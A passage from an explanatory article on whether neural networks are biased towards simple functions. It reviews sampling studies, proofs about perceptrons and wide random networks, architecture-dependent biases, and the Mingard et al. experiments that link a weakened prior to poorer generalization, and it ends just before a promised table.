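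K̃(x) = log2(n), if x is all zeros or all ones;

K̃(x) = log2(n) × [N_w(x) + N_w(x reversed)] / 2, otherwise.

N_w is the number of "words" into which the algorithm divides the string. Reading from left to right, it ends each word as soon as the current stretch of bits is one that hasn't appeared before. Take the irregular 16-bit string 0001101001000101. It splits into six words:

0 | 001 | 10 | 100 | 1000 | 101

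The last word is a repeat, because the string ends before anything new appears. The string also splits into six words when read backwards. Since log2(16) = 4, the estimate is 4 × 6 = 24, compared with 4 for a string of 16 zeros.

The complexity measure multiplies the number of words in a string by log2(n) because a long random string of n bits splits into roughly n / log2(n) words. The product is then about n, as it should be for a string with no shorter description. For 128 bits, log2(n) is 7. The string 0101...01, which represents the function that copies the last input bit to the output, splits into three words (0, 1 and all the rest), so its complexity is 21. Averaging the forward and backward word counts makes the scale finer, but it still moves in steps of 3.5, so a very large number of functions share each value.

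### Does probability fall with complexity?

Sampling shows a bias towards simple functions in the part of the prior that it can reach. In the 10^8 draws, the highest probability at each level of complexity fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose. Many functions had probabilities well below this maximum, which the simplicity bias bound allows.

Every draw produces a string with an LZ complexity, so a histogram of complexities can include even functions seen only once. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) made such histograms from 10^8 draws in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, the preprint of their 2025 paper. The histogram was nearly flat for a tanh network with ordinary weight scale, whose prior closely resembled that of a ReLU network, while strings chosen by coin tosses were concentrated at high complexity.

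We would expect a flat histogram if P(f) falls with complexity as fast as the number of functions grows. A flat histogram therefore provides some evidence about functions too rare for us to estimate their probabilities from individual counts. This evidence is indirect because it depends on how many functions have each LZ value, and the count of 2^K holds for an ideal compressor, not necessarily for LZ.

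### Other measures of simplicity

The LZ estimate treats a Boolean function as a string, which is only one way to describe it. Valle Pérez and colleagues also tried measures that use the function's inputs more directly:

- *Expression size.* An algorithm looks for a short formula for the function, made of ANDs joined by ORs, and counts the operations.
- *Sensitivity.* This adds up how often the output changes when one input bit flips and how often it changes when two do.
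- *Critical sample ratio.* This is the fraction of inputs for which flipping some single bit changes the output.
- *Entropy.* This is low if the outputs are mostly zeros or mostly ones, and highest if they are evenly split.

As with LZ complexity, the most probable functions had low complexity under all the other measures. The measures also correlated with one another across the sampled functions.

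The complexity measures can still give very different results for a particular function. The function that copies the last input bit needs no operations, and its sensitivity is 0.43, compared with about 1 for a random function. But it has the maximum entropy, because half of its outputs are ones, and the maximum critical sample ratio of 1, because flipping the last bit always changes the output. Parity, which outputs 1 if the number of ones in the input is odd, can be described in a few words, but writing it as ANDs joined by ORs takes 64 terms with seven variables each. The agreement between the measures makes it unlikely that the trend comes from a quirk of the LZ algorithm, but it also means that sampling hasn't identified any one of them as the kind of simplicity that networks favour.

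At least in perceptrons, some preference for simple functions remains even when entropy, the crudest of these measures, is held fixed, so it isn't just a preference for functions with few ones or few zeros. The 2019 study by Mingard and colleagues tested this using perceptrons with no bias term, looking only at functions with exactly 64 ones, which all have the same entropy. The seven most common were the functions that copy one of the seven inputs.

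### Changing how the parameters are drawn

The results do not seem to depend much on how the parameters are drawn. Valle Pérez and colleagues tried uniform distributions and bell curves of different widths. The ranked frequencies hardly changed, and plots of probability against LZ complexity looked similar. In 2023, Mingard and colleagues likewise found that the prior of a ReLU network barely changes with the weight scale.

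The simplicity bias is less sensitive to weight scale in ReLU networks than in tanh networks, partly because a ReLU neuron's output is proportional to its input when that input is positive. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling every weight multiplies the output by a positive number, which leaves its sign, and therefore the function, unchanged. With bias terms, the scale of the weights matters only relative to the scale of the bias terms. Tanh neurons level off for large inputs and don't have this property, and changing their weight scale can weaken the simplicity bias considerably.

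The shape of the weight distribution has a small effect too. For perceptrons, uniform and bell-curve weights gave almost identical ranked frequencies, but among functions with the same number of ones, the preference for simple functions was slightly weaker with uniform weights. These tests used standard distributions with independent weights. A distribution designed to favour particular complex functions would give a different prior.

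### Labelling photographs

For larger networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues had to estimate instead of count. They used a four-layer convolutional network, a type designed for images. It assigned one of two labels to each of 1,000 CIFAR10 images, so there were 2^1000, or about 10^301, possible labellings. They drew 250 random parameter settings, recorded the labelling each one produced, and estimated each labelling's complexity and probability.

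The measure of complexity was the critical sample ratio, which is the fraction of the 1,000 images that are critical. An image is critical if another possible image within a fixed distance r of it gets a different label. The ratio is higher when the network's decision boundaries (the places where the label changes) run close to more of the images. The measured value depends on r and on how thoroughly one searches for a nearby image with a different label, since there are far too many nearby images to check them all.

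The researchers estimated the probability of a labelling using the Gaussian process limit. When the layers of a random network are very wide, its outputs on any fixed set of images follow a joint Gaussian distribution, and a kernel computed from the architecture gives how strongly the outputs for two images vary together. The probability of a labelling is the probability that all 1,000 outputs have the required signs. This probability has no exact formula, so the researchers approximated it numerically with a method called expectation propagation.

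The labellings with lower critical sample ratios had higher estimated probabilities, in line with the results for Boolean functions.

The two steps of the estimate have been checked to different degrees. Ten MNIST images have only 1,024 possible labellings, so Valle Pérez and colleagues could estimate their probabilities by counting samples. They drew 10^7 samples from a network with two hidden layers of 784 neurons and from the corresponding Gaussian process, and the frequencies agreed very well. For 1,000 images, they could only compare expectation propagation with another approximation. The logarithms of the two estimates differed by less than about 10%. For a labelling with a probability of 10^(−300), a 10% difference in the logarithm is a factor of 10^30 in the probability. Such an estimate can still support a trend across hundreds of orders of magnitude, but not a precise comparison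 of two labellings with similar probabilities.

A typical kernel gives similar images similar outputs, so labellings that change abruptly between neighbouring images tend to be improbable. These abrupt changes also raise the critical sample ratio, so the test's measures of probability and complexity are not fully independent. The result is good evidence that the network is biased towards smooth labellings, but weaker evidence of a general bias towards labellings with short descriptions. Because all 250 labellings came from random networks, the test also couldn't find simple labellings that such networks rarely or never produce.

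### What is out of reach

The number of draws limits how small a probability counting can measure, and faster computers hardly help. A billion draws per second since the beginning of the universe would total about 4 × 10^26. That would be too few for the MNIST experiment with 100 images, where the researchers think the probabilities span more than 30 orders of magnitude, and with 1,000 images it would miss almost all the functions.

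Sampling can still measure overall properties of the functions that random networks compute. In 2023, Mingard and colleagues drew 20,000 networks and plotted the distribution of critical sample ratios for 1,000 MNIST images. This works because each draw adds to the distribution, even if its labelling never appears again. The distribution gives the total probability at each level of complexity, but not the probability of any particular labelling.

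The functions that matter most for generalization are those that label real photographs correctly. A random network is so unlikely to compute one of them that direct sampling will not find it. Comparing its probability with that of the many functions that fit the same training images but fail on new ones requires estimating two probabilities this small.

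## What has been proved about random networks?

Mathematical proofs can cover functions that sampling can't reach, at least in simplified networks. The simplest such proof concerns the perceptron. In 2019, Mingard and colleagues proved that if a perceptron has random weights and no bias term, the number of inputs it labels 1 is uniformly distributed. With n input bits, and T for the number of inputs labelled 1,

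P(T = t) = 2^(−n) for t = 0, 1, ..., 2^n − 1.

T can't equal 2^n, because the input of all zeros always gives a sum of 0, which counts as label 0.

The proof assumes that the inputs are all strings of n zeros and ones, that reversing the sign of any weight leaves the weight distribution unchanged, and that exact ties between sums of weights have probability zero. Bell curves and uniform distributions centred on zero meet both conditions on the weights, whatever their width. The 27-setting example with weights of −1, 0 and 1 doesn't meet the second, because ties are common there.

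### Why every count is equally likely

The proof draws the sizes of the weights first and their signs afterwards. By the symmetry assumption, all 2^n combinations of signs are equally probable. It is therefore enough to show that, once the sizes are fixed, each combination gives a different T. For two weights of sizes 1 and 3, this is easy to check:

| Weights w1, w2 | Sum for input 01 | Sum for input 10 | Sum for input 11 | Inputs labelled 1 |
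|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| −1, 3 | 3 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, −3 | −3 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| −1, −3 | −3 | −1 | −4 | 0 |

In general, let A be the set of positive weights, and let s(A) be the sum of their sizes. Each input switches on some set B of weights. Let C contain the weights that are in A or B but not both. The perceptron's sum for this input is s(A) − s(C), so the label is 1 exactly when s(C) is smaller than s(A). As B runs through all 2^n sets, so does C. T is therefore the number of sets with a smaller sum than A, which is A's position when all the sets are ranked by their sums. If no two sets have the same sum, each set has its own position, so each value of T occurs for exactly one combination of signs.

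### Comparison with uniformly chosen functions

With seven input bits, constant 0 is the only function with T = 0, so a random perceptron computes it with probability 1/128. If all 2^128 functions were equally probable, its probability would be 2^(−128), about 3 × 10^36 times smaller. Choosing a function uniformly is like tossing a fair coin for each of the 128 labels, so T is nearly always close to 64. About 96% of all functions have between 53 and 75 ones, but only 18% of random perceptrons compute a function in that range.

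Individual functions with very few or very many 1s are relatively probable because each value of T, the number of 1s, has the same total probability and few functions share an extreme value. A perceptron with seven inputs can express only seven functions with a single 1. Together they have a probability of 1/128, so each has a probability of 1/896. With five inputs, Mingard and colleagues found 370 functions with 16 ones among their 32 labels. Their average probability is at most about 1 in 12,000, compared with 1 in 32 for constant 0.

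Lopsided functions, which give almost all inputs the same label, also have short formulas. A formula can represent each input labelled 1 as an AND of n terms and join these with ORs, which takes n × t − 1 connectives for t ones. If there are fewer zeros than ones, an equally short formula can be built from the zeros. With seven inputs, the number of ones, T, is at most 6 or at least 122 with probability 13/128. At least 10% of random perceptrons therefore compute a function that needs no more than 41 connectives, though only about 3 in 10^29 of all functions are that lopsided. This proves that a bias exists, which the coding argument does not, because it also holds for an unbiased map.

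A bias term b adds the same number to the sum for every input. If b is tiny, it affects only the all-zeros input, whose label now depends on the sign of b. The probability of constant 0 then drops to 1/256, constant 1 becomes possible with the same probability, and each number of 1s in between still has probability 1/128. As the typical size of b grows, it increasingly outweighs the inputs, and the probability of each constant function approaches one half.

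### Is the preference only for lopsided labels?

If a fraction p of a function's labels are 1, its label entropy is

H = −p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p),

which is 0 for a constant function and 1 for an even split. For seven inputs, the average is about 0.72 for random perceptrons and 0.99 for uniformly chosen functions.

Low label entropy implies low complexity because there are few lopsided functions. About 5.4 billion functions have exactly 6 ones among 128 labels, so about 32 bits are enough to identify one. Identifying a function with 64 ones takes about 124 bits, almost as many as writing out all the labels.

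Simple functions do not always have low label entropy. Most functions with 64 ones are complex, but parity and the functions that copy one input bit also have 64 ones, and short programs can compute them. A preference for low label entropy would not favour these simple functions over complex ones with the same number of ones.

Perceptrons do have some bias of this kind. Sampling had already shown that the copying functions are the most common functions with 64 ones, and Mingard and colleagues calculated their exact probability for uniformly distributed weights. To copy the last bit, a perceptron needs a positive last weight that is larger than the combined size of the other weights, which must all be negative. With n inputs, the signs are right with probability 2^(−n) and the sizes with probability 1/n!. For five inputs, this gives 1 in 3,840, about three times the average for functions with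 16 ones. With normally distributed weights, the copying functions were about ten times as probable as the average.

Another sign is that the most probable functions with 64 ones are more probable than the most probable functions with 47 ones, even though their label entropy is higher. An even split allows very regular patterns, such as 0101...01, that are impossible with 47 ones.

The researchers suggest a geometric reason. The weights that produce a given function form a cone defined by linear inequalities such as w1 + w2 < w3. Complex functions typically need more inequalities that involve three or more weights. These inequalities may narrow the cone and so make the function less probable, but this is a conjecture.

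The preference for lopsided labels can also disappear completely if the input bits are −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. Reversing every bit then reverses the sign of the perceptron's sum, so opposite inputs always get opposite labels and every function has exactly as many ones as zeros. Yet in small perceptrons with these inputs, some functions were still much more probable than others, and the probable ones tended to have lower LZ complexity. The preference for lopsided labels returns quickly as layers are added.

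### The Gaussian process limit

Proofs about deeper networks usually rely on the Gaussian process limit. The outputs of a very wide random network are jointly Gaussian because each neuron adds up a great many independent random terms, and the central limit theorem applies to their sum. Let φ(x) be the network's final output for input x, before the threshold turns it into a label. Its average over random networks is zero, so the kernel

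K(x, x′) = average of φ(x)φ(x′) over random networks

describes the distribution completely. One number for each pair of inputs thus replaces all the individual weights. Researchers use the kernel to estimate marginal likelihoods and to compare activation functions, as well as in proofs.

Dividing the kernel by the standard deviations of the two outputs gives their correlation ρ. The network gives the two inputs different labels with probability arccos(ρ)/π, which is 50% for ρ = 0 and 0 for ρ = 1. Without bias terms, adding a ReLU layer changes the correlation to

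ρ_new = [√(1 − ρ²) + (π − arccos ρ) ρ] / π,

which is always larger than ρ unless ρ is already 1. Starting from ρ = 0, three added layers raise the correlation to 0.32, 0.49 and 0.60. The probability of different labels falls from 50% to 40%, 34% and 29%.

In 2019, Mingard and colleagues used this formula to prove that, in infinitely wide networks without bias terms, each added ReLU layer lowers the average label entropy or leaves it unchanged for any set of inputs. With bias terms, the proof works only if they are large enough or the network already has enough layers. Without an activation function, added layers give the same distribution of T as a single perceptron.

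This kind of simplicity isn't always useful. As the number of layers grows, the two constant functions take up almost all the probability, so an extremely deep random network nearly always gives every input the same label.

### How many input bits must change?

De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, used the Gaussian process limit to study how sensitive a random network is to its input. They considered strings of n bits, each −1 or 1, and deep ReLU networks with weights and bias terms drawn from bell curves. For these inputs, the correlation between two outputs depends only on the fraction of bits that differ. They proved two results for large n:

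- If one flips the bits of a string in random order, the average number of flips before the label changes grows in proportion to n. An informal argument gives at least n/4, and simulations gave about n/3.
- The nearest string with a different label is, on average, at least √(n / (2π ln n)) flips away.

For 1,000 bits, this means that changing the label takes roughly 330 random flips, or about 5 well-chosen ones. For a function chosen uniformly from all possible functions, it takes 2 random flips on average, because each flip has an even chance of changing the label. One well-chosen flip is also enough, because at least one of the n strings that differ from the input by a single bit almost certainly has the other label.

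The informal argument for n/4 treats the output as a random walk. If we scale the output to have a variance of 1, flipping one bit changes it by a random amount with a variance of at most about 4/n. If the changes are independent, the total change after h flips has a variance of at most about 4h/n. This reaches 1 after about n/4 flips, when the change is large enough to reverse the sign of a typical output.

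The nearest string with a different label is much closer because there are so many strings. Suppose the original output is z and a flip has the full variance of 4/n. A string h flips away then has the other label with probability roughly e^(−z²n/8h). For h around √n, there are about e^((h/2) ln n) strings h flips away. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of these strings with the other label, which becomes large at about h = (z/2)√(n / ln n). Averaging over the possible sizes of z gives the formula.

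In simulations of networks with two hidden layers, the nearest string was about 0.405 × √(n / ln n) flips away, close to the theoretical coefficient of 0.399. The Gaussian approximation worked well for about 100 or more inputs. For seven inputs, the formula gives 0.76 flips, which is less than the smallest possible distance of 1, so the theorem gives no useful bound for the small Boolean network used in the sampling experiments. With other activation functions, the distances grow with n in the same way, but the constants can be much smaller in deep networks.

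De Palma and colleagues state that all functions this insensitive to changes in their input have low Kolmogorov complexity, but that some functions of low complexity are very sensitive. Parity, for example, has a short program, but its output changes whenever a single input bit flips. They therefore conclude that the probability of a random network computing parity is exponentially small in n.

### The missing exponential law

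De Palma and colleagues presented their result as settling the conjecture that random deep networks are biased towards simple functions, but it does so only if "simple" means insensitive to changes in the input. None of the theorems about label entropy and sensitivity establishes the exponential dependence on Kolmogorov complexity that Valle Pérez and colleagues had claimed. The coding argument gives the exponential form, but only as an upper bound.

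*Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025) narrows this gap with proofs for a toy network. It matches two-layer networks with discrete weights one-to-one with formulas made of ANDs joined by ORs. Each hidden neuron represents one AND. A first-layer weight of 1 puts a variable into the AND, −1 puts in its negation, and 0 leaves it out. The formula's length, counted in variables and negated variables, is therefore the number of non-zero first-layer weights. The paper defines a function's complexity as the length of its shortest formula.

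The doctoral thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025) bounds P(f) for three families of functions when the first-layer weights are uniformly random and the hidden layer has 2^(n−1) neurons. The probability of the constant functions approaches 1 as n grows. A function that outputs 1 on a small number t of inputs has a probability of at least about 2^(−ct(4/3)^n), where c is a constant, and a complexity of at most nt. For fixed n, both the exponent and the upper bound on complexity are proportional to t, as an exponential law would require.

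The law does not hold for the parity of k input bits, which has a complexity of k × 2^(k−1) and a probability of about 2^(−ck2^(n−1)), with a different constant c. Going from k = 1 to k = 4 raises the complexity from 1 to 32 but only quadruples the exponent. For large n, copying a bit (the case k = 1) is far less probable than a function that outputs 1 for exactly one input, although copying has a complexity of 1 and the other function has a complexity of n. A single exponential law therefore doesn't fit all three families. Formula length also differs from Kolmogorov complexity, most clearly for parity.

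*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) relates Kolmogorov complexity itself to the size of a network's weights. It studies transformers (the architecture behind most language models) that apply the same layer repeatedly and can run any program. If the weights have a fixed precision, the smallest norm of any weights that compute a function f, in suitable units, approaches K(f) / log2 K(f) as K(f) grows. This theorem is about the setting of the weights with the smallest norm, whereas P(f) depends on how many settings compute f.

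Musat also tried to extend the result to networks of increasing size whose weights are drawn independently at random. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the probability of drawing a network with a small norm goes to zero. If it stays finite, almost all networks produce no output. The prior over programs is still unknown for networks in which the number of non-zero weights keeps growing.

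## Does the bias depend on the architecture?

The seven-bit experiments of Valle Pérez and colleagues used ReLU networks. Networks with other activation functions can behave quite differently, and a few have no bias towards simple functions. Much of the difference comes from how random layers transform two similar inputs.

### Order and chaos

When two inputs that differ in a single bit pass through the same random layers, the effect on that difference depends on the network's regime. In the ordered regime, each layer makes the two signals more alike, so a deep network gives both inputs almost the same output. In the chaotic regime, layers enlarge small differences, so the outputs end up clearly different however similar the inputs were.

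The activation function and the sizes of the weights and bias terms determine the regime. A tanh neuron, for example, is nearly linear for small inputs and levels off at −1 and 1 for large ones. With small weights, the signals stay in the linear part and shrink from layer to layer, so the bias terms, which are the same for both inputs, make up a growing share of the signal. With large weights, most neurons sit near −1 or 1, and a small change in the input can switch some of them from one to the other.

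The process goes further in deeper networks. Let χ₁ be the factor by which one layer multiplies a very small difference between two signals. The network is ordered if χ₁ is below 1 and chaotic if it is above 1. According to *Deep Information Propagation* (2016), the correlation between two signals approaches its final value exponentially, over a characteristic number of layers that becomes infinite at χ₁ = 1. A network near this boundary can therefore be very deep and still preserve some information about how similar its inputs were.

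For very wide networks, one can follow the correlation layer by layer. By convention, each weight has variance σ_w²/N, where N is the number of neurons feeding into the layer, and each bias term has variance σ_b². Let q be the variance of the signals and r their covariance. A layer of erf neurons, whose S-shaped response resembles tanh, changes the covariance to

r_new = σ_w² (2/π) arcsin(2r / (1 + 2q)) + σ_b²,

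and setting r = q gives the new variance. Consider two strings of seven bits, written as −1 and 1, that differ in one bit. Their correlation is 5/7, or 0.71, and a single threshold unit without a bias term gives them different labels 25% of the time. After ten hidden layers, the results are:

| Activation and variances | Correlation of outputs | Probability of different labels |
|---|---|---|
| erf, σ_w² = 0.5, σ_b² = 0.1 (ordered) | 0.9997 | under 1% |
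| ReLU, any σ_w², σ_b² = 0 | 0.92 | 13% |
| erf, σ_w² = 4, σ_b² = 0 (chaotic) | 0.17 | 45% |

Without bias terms, ReLU layers slowly raise the correlation between two inputs' signals at every weight scale. They multiply very small differences by exactly 1 relative to the size of the signals, so a ReLU network stays on the boundary between the ordered and chaotic regimes. An erf or tanh network can cross into the chaotic regime as its weights grow.

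### Measuring the bias with eigenvalues

Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, asked whether the simplicity bias holds for every architecture. They started with products of the input bits, with each bit again written as −1 or 1. Seven bits have 128 such products: the constant 1 (a product of no bits), the seven single bits, the 21 products of two bits, and so on up to the product of all seven, which gives their parity. The degree of a product is the number of bits in it. Every function of seven bits is a weighted sum of these 128 products.

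In the Gaussian process limit, the weights in this sum are independent and normally distributed. The output of a random network is

φ(x) = Σ_S √μ_|S| × g_S × x^S,

where S runs over all sets of bits, x^S is the product of the bits in S, |S| is its degree, and each g_S is an independent standard normal number. The numbers μ_0 to μ_7 are the eigenvalues of the network's kernel. They give the variance that each product of a given degree contributes to the output. If μ_0 is much larger than the rest, a random network is almost constant. If all the eigenvalues are equal, the outputs for the 128 inputs are independent of one another, and every Boolean function is equally probable.

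For a ReLU network with two hidden layers and σ_w² = σ_b² = 2, the constant product accounted for more than 80% of the variance. Yang and Salman also drew 10,000 networks of this kind with 40 neurons per layer, and more than 10% of them computed the same function. That is about ten times what the rank law predicts, probably in part because large bias terms favour constant functions.

By contrast, erf networks without bias terms always give opposite inputs opposite labels, as perceptrons do, so all the even eigenvalues are zero and the networks cannot produce constant functions. Most of the variance came from the seven single bits, but larger weights spread it more evenly over the higher degrees. At σ_w² = 4, no function appeared twice in 10,000 draws.

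With 32 layers and σ_w² = 4, the remaining eigenvalues were all equal. Such a network is equally likely to compute any of the 2^64 functions that give opposite inputs opposite labels, so it has no simplicity bias apart from that symmetry. It is as likely to copy one bit as to compute the parity of all seven or to follow a patternless list of labels with the same symmetry.

The eigenvalues are much better evidence for this than the sampling. A function with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would usually be missing from 10,000 draws, even though it would be more than 10^33 times as probable as the average function. So the two-layer erf network could be enormously biased even though no function repeated in its sample. The result for 32 layers doesn't have this weakness, but it describes infinitely wide networks.

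Yang and Salman also proved that a weak preference for low degrees survives in all fully connected networks, whatever the activation function:

μ_0 ≥ μ_2 ≥ μ_4 ≥ ... and μ_1 ≥ μ_3 ≥ μ_5 ≥ ...

Among products of even degree, and separately among those of odd degree, a product of higher degree never gets more variance than one of lower degree. The bias towards low degrees can therefore disappear but not reverse. Higher degrees may still account for most of the total variance because they have more products. In the 32-layer erf network, for example, the products of three and five bits together account for seven-eighths of the variance.

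The effect of depth on the bias varies with the degree. For inputs of 128 bits, Yang and Salman found that each degree's share of the variance was largest at a particular depth and smaller in deeper networks. This optimal depth was greater for higher degrees, and the effect was much stronger for erf than for ReLU.

Yang and Salman acknowledge that degree is an imperfect measure of simplicity. Parity has the highest possible degree, but a very short program can compute it. Eigenvalues that fall with degree therefore show a preference for functions that low-degree polynomials approximate well. This overlaps with a preference for functions with short descriptions, but the two are not the same.

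### A preferred level of complexity

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, compared a wider range of network components. Most of their random networks took two numbers between −1 and 1 as input and returned one number. The researchers evaluated each network on a grid of 64 by 64 points, which gives a greyscale picture of its function, and measured the picture's complexity in three ways:

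- *Frequency.* They split the picture into waves and took the average frequency, giving stronger waves more weight.
- *Polynomial order.* They did the same with polynomials of increasing order instead of waves.
- *Compressibility.* They rounded the values to ten levels and counted the entries in the dictionary that a Lempel-Ziv algorithm builds.

The measures agreed closely. The table gives the main effects.

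| Component | Complexity of random networks |
|---|---|
| ReLU | Low at every depth and weight scale tested |
| GELU, Swish, SELU (relatives of ReLU) | Low, but rises slightly with depth or weight scale |
| Tanh, Gaussian, sine | Rises steeply with depth and weight scale |
| Wider layers | No effect |
| Layer normalization | Weight scale stops mattering |
| Residual connections | Among the lowest levels for all activations, at any depth |
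| Gating | Higher, especially with more depth or larger weights |

Layer normalization rescales the signals in each layer to a mean of zero and a variance of one, which cancels any change in the overall size of the weights. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, so signals can bypass the nonlinear steps that would otherwise build up complexity. Gating multiplies two signals, as transformers' attention layers do.

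Teney and colleagues conclude that each architecture is biased towards a particular level of complexity, which nearly all its random networks share and which need not be low. As a counterexample to any universal bias, they built a network out of sine waves with fixed frequencies and random strengths. Its random functions look like white noise. Gradient descent can train it like any other network, but they found it useless in practice because it isn't biased towards any level of complexity.

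These experiments measure what a typical random network computes, not the probabilities of individual functions. They show that the typical outcome depends on the architecture, but P(f) may still fall with complexity even when the preferred complexity is high.

The bias also depends on the choice of inputs. Virtually all the ReLU networks in *Neural Redshift* had low complexity, while networks with Boolean inputs and a prior very similar to that of ReLU networks spread almost evenly over the LZ scale. A likely reason is that neighbouring points on a fine grid are nearly identical, so a continuous function changes little between them, whereas even the nearest corners of a seven-dimensional cube are far apart.

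### Random transformers

Transformers also tend towards simple functions before training, but not towards every function with a short description. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, measured how often flipping one random bit changed the output, mostly for strings of 20 bits. Random transformers were far less sensitive to these flips than LSTMs, an older kind of sequence model, when the weights were large, and somewhat less sensitive at ordinary weight scales. Both were below the 50% expected of a function chosen uniformly at random. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, proved that a random transformer almost surely has some inputs for which no single flip changes the label, once the inputs are long enough.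 At those lengths, functions without such inputs have probability zero. They include parity and "copy the first bit", which both have very short programs. The proof doesn't establish how long the inputs must be, and transformers do learn to copy the first bit at moderate lengths.

### Tasks that favour another bias

If an architecture's preferred complexity still matters after training, architectures that prefer more complex functions should do better on complex targets. Teney and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training networks to add several integers and report whether the sum's remainder after division by M is in the lower part of its range. The label changes more often when M is smaller, and they used M = 10, 7 and 4. ReLU networks fit the training data in all three versions but generalized only for M = 10. Some networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine activations solved all three when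 the researchers multiplied the inputs to each activation by a suitable constant, and harder versions needed a larger constant. Other activations failed at every setting, so matching the complexity of the target wasn't sufficient.

A low preferred complexity can also make a network learn the wrong pattern. In another experiment, the researchers attached a band of colour to images of handwritten digits, and both the colour and the digit predicted the training label. Networks with a low preferred complexity relied on the colour. Accuracy on the digits was highest at an intermediate preferred complexity and fell at higher ones.

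Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, used an algorithm to design the activation function. They represented it as about 50 points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network with the current activation, and an outer loop adjusted the points to improve performance on held-out data. Each round started from new random weights, so the activation couldn't adapt to just one network.

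On image classification, learned activations were only slightly better than ReLU. A search that started from ReLU ended very close to GELU, an activation already in wide use. When the same networks had to output the class as a number, such as 7 for a picture of a seven, learned activations were clearly better than ReLU, and more accurate networks computed more complex functions. On 16 tabular datasets, where ordinary networks often do worse than decision trees, networks with learned activations matched the trees. The best level of complexity varied between these datasets, and for some it was low.

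Complexity can't fully explain these gains. On a dataset of house numbers, networks with ReLU and networks with learned activations reached different accuracies at the same measured complexity. An activation designed for one dataset may also suit that dataset in ways unrelated to complexity, or make training easier. The image and table results are therefore stronger evidence that ReLU isn't always the best choice than that its simplicity bias always limits its accuracy.

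### What the objection refutes

Yang and Salman's 32-layer network is a counterexample to the claim that all neural networks are biased towards simple functions, since it is an ordinary fully connected network apart from its unusual weight scale and depth. But it doesn't contradict the measurements on ReLU networks, where Yang and Salman reproduced the bias and *Neural Redshift* found it unusually robust. Residual connections and layer normalization, which are common in modern networks, also favour low complexity or preserve it when weights are large.

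The objection changes what the bias can explain. If the bias were a property of every network, it would come from the general nature of maps from parameters to functions. If it depends on ReLU and similar components, one must also explain why practitioners use them. Teney and colleagues suggest that engineers kept the designs that worked on real data, and that these happened to favour simple functions. The parameter-function map could then still explain why a standard network generalizes, but the map would have a bias that suits real data because of how engineers selected the network's design.

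The Oxford group around Valle Pérez, Mingard and Louis accepts that the bias varies. Mingard and colleagues test whether a weaker bias harms generalization by using tanh networks, whose bias weakens as σ_w rises from 1 to 8 and the networks become chaotic.

Their main reply is that a weakened bias can still be very strong. They call the network with σ_w = 8 "artefactual", yet estimate that its simplest functions are about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. Complex functions are so much more numerous that the network still nearly always computes one. A sample without repeats, or with a high typical complexity, therefore doesn't show that a network lacks the bias. This reply doesn't apply to the 32-layer erf network, whose eigenvalues show directly that the preference for simple functions has disappeared.

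The group aims to explain only why flexible models generalize at all, so it also sets aside many choices of architecture, which merely make a good model better. But the difference between an ordinary and a strongly chaotic tanh network bears on that question, as Mingard and colleagues' own use of these networks implies.

### Do the constants predict the differences?

The simplicity bias bound doesn't predict which architectures will be strongly biased, because the usual estimate of its slope a is the same for any two networks that can express the same functions. Mingard and colleagues' tanh network, with ten layers of 40 neurons, can express all 2^128 Boolean functions of seven bits whether σ_w is 1 or 8, but the measured priors are very different. The other constant, b, usually comes from a fit to sampled outputs, so it reflects such a difference only after the networks have been sampled.

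The conditions of the coding argument don't exclude the chaotic networks either. The argument requires a map with a short description, and changing σ_w from 1 to 8 changes only one number in that description. The 32-layer erf network is just as easy to describe, and it satisfies the bound even though it gives the simplest functions, the constant ones, a probability of zero.

The kernel predicts many of the differences, at least for wide networks. Its eigenvalues can be calculated from the activation function, depth and variances without sampling any networks. Mingard and colleagues object that kernel theories describe precisely how a model's bias must match its task, but not why it so often does. The objection is fair, but the coding argument doesn't explain the match either, since it applies equally to networks whose bias doesn't match their task. The eigenvalues also rank functions by degree,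 so they don't show that a function's probability falls exponentially with its description length.

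## Does weakening the bias harm generalization?

Random networks could favour simple functions without this bias being the reason that trained networks generalize. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard et al., *Nature Communications*, January 2025) tests the link directly by changing the prior and checking whether generalization changes with it.

Their tanh networks had ten layers of 40 neurons and computed Boolean functions of seven bits. To weaken the bias, the researchers raised σ_w, the scale of the starting weights, from 1 to 8, which makes the networks chaotic. Each trial had four steps:

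1. Take a target function of known LZ complexity.
2. Pick 64 of the 128 inputs at random as the training set.
3. Draw random weights and train the network with a variant of SGD until it first fits all 64 examples.
4. Count the errors on the other 64 inputs.

The experiment used 1,000 trials for each target. For comparison, it included an unbiased learner, which picks uniformly at random among the 2^64 functions that fit the training set.

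Networks with σ_w = 8 made clearly more errors than networks with σ_w = 1 on simple targets, but both did badly on very complex ones. The unbiased learner got about half of the unseen inputs wrong whatever the target. In the paper's supplement, Mingard, Rees and colleagues report that generalization worsened as they moved the networks further into the chaotic regime by enlarging the weights or adding layers.

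With σ_w = 1, the function that training found most often was usually simpler than the target, whereas with σ_w = 8, training usually found functions more complex than the target.

### Counting the functions at each level of complexity

The network with σ_w = 8 fails to generalize even though it is still strongly biased towards simple functions, because there are so many complex functions. Counting the functions at each level of complexity shows how strong the bias must be for a network to generalize.

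There are 2^K strings of K bits, and each can be the shortest program for at most one function, so about 2^K functions have complexity K. With an ideal measure of complexity, half of the 2^128 Boolean functions have the maximum complexity, a quarter are one bit simpler, and so on. The total probability at a given level, P(K), is therefore about 2^K times the probability of a typical function there. If P(f) is proportional to 2^(−αK), then

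P(K) ∝ 2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K).

When α = 1, the two factors cancel and P(K) is flat. The table shows the effect of other values of α for K from 0 to 128.

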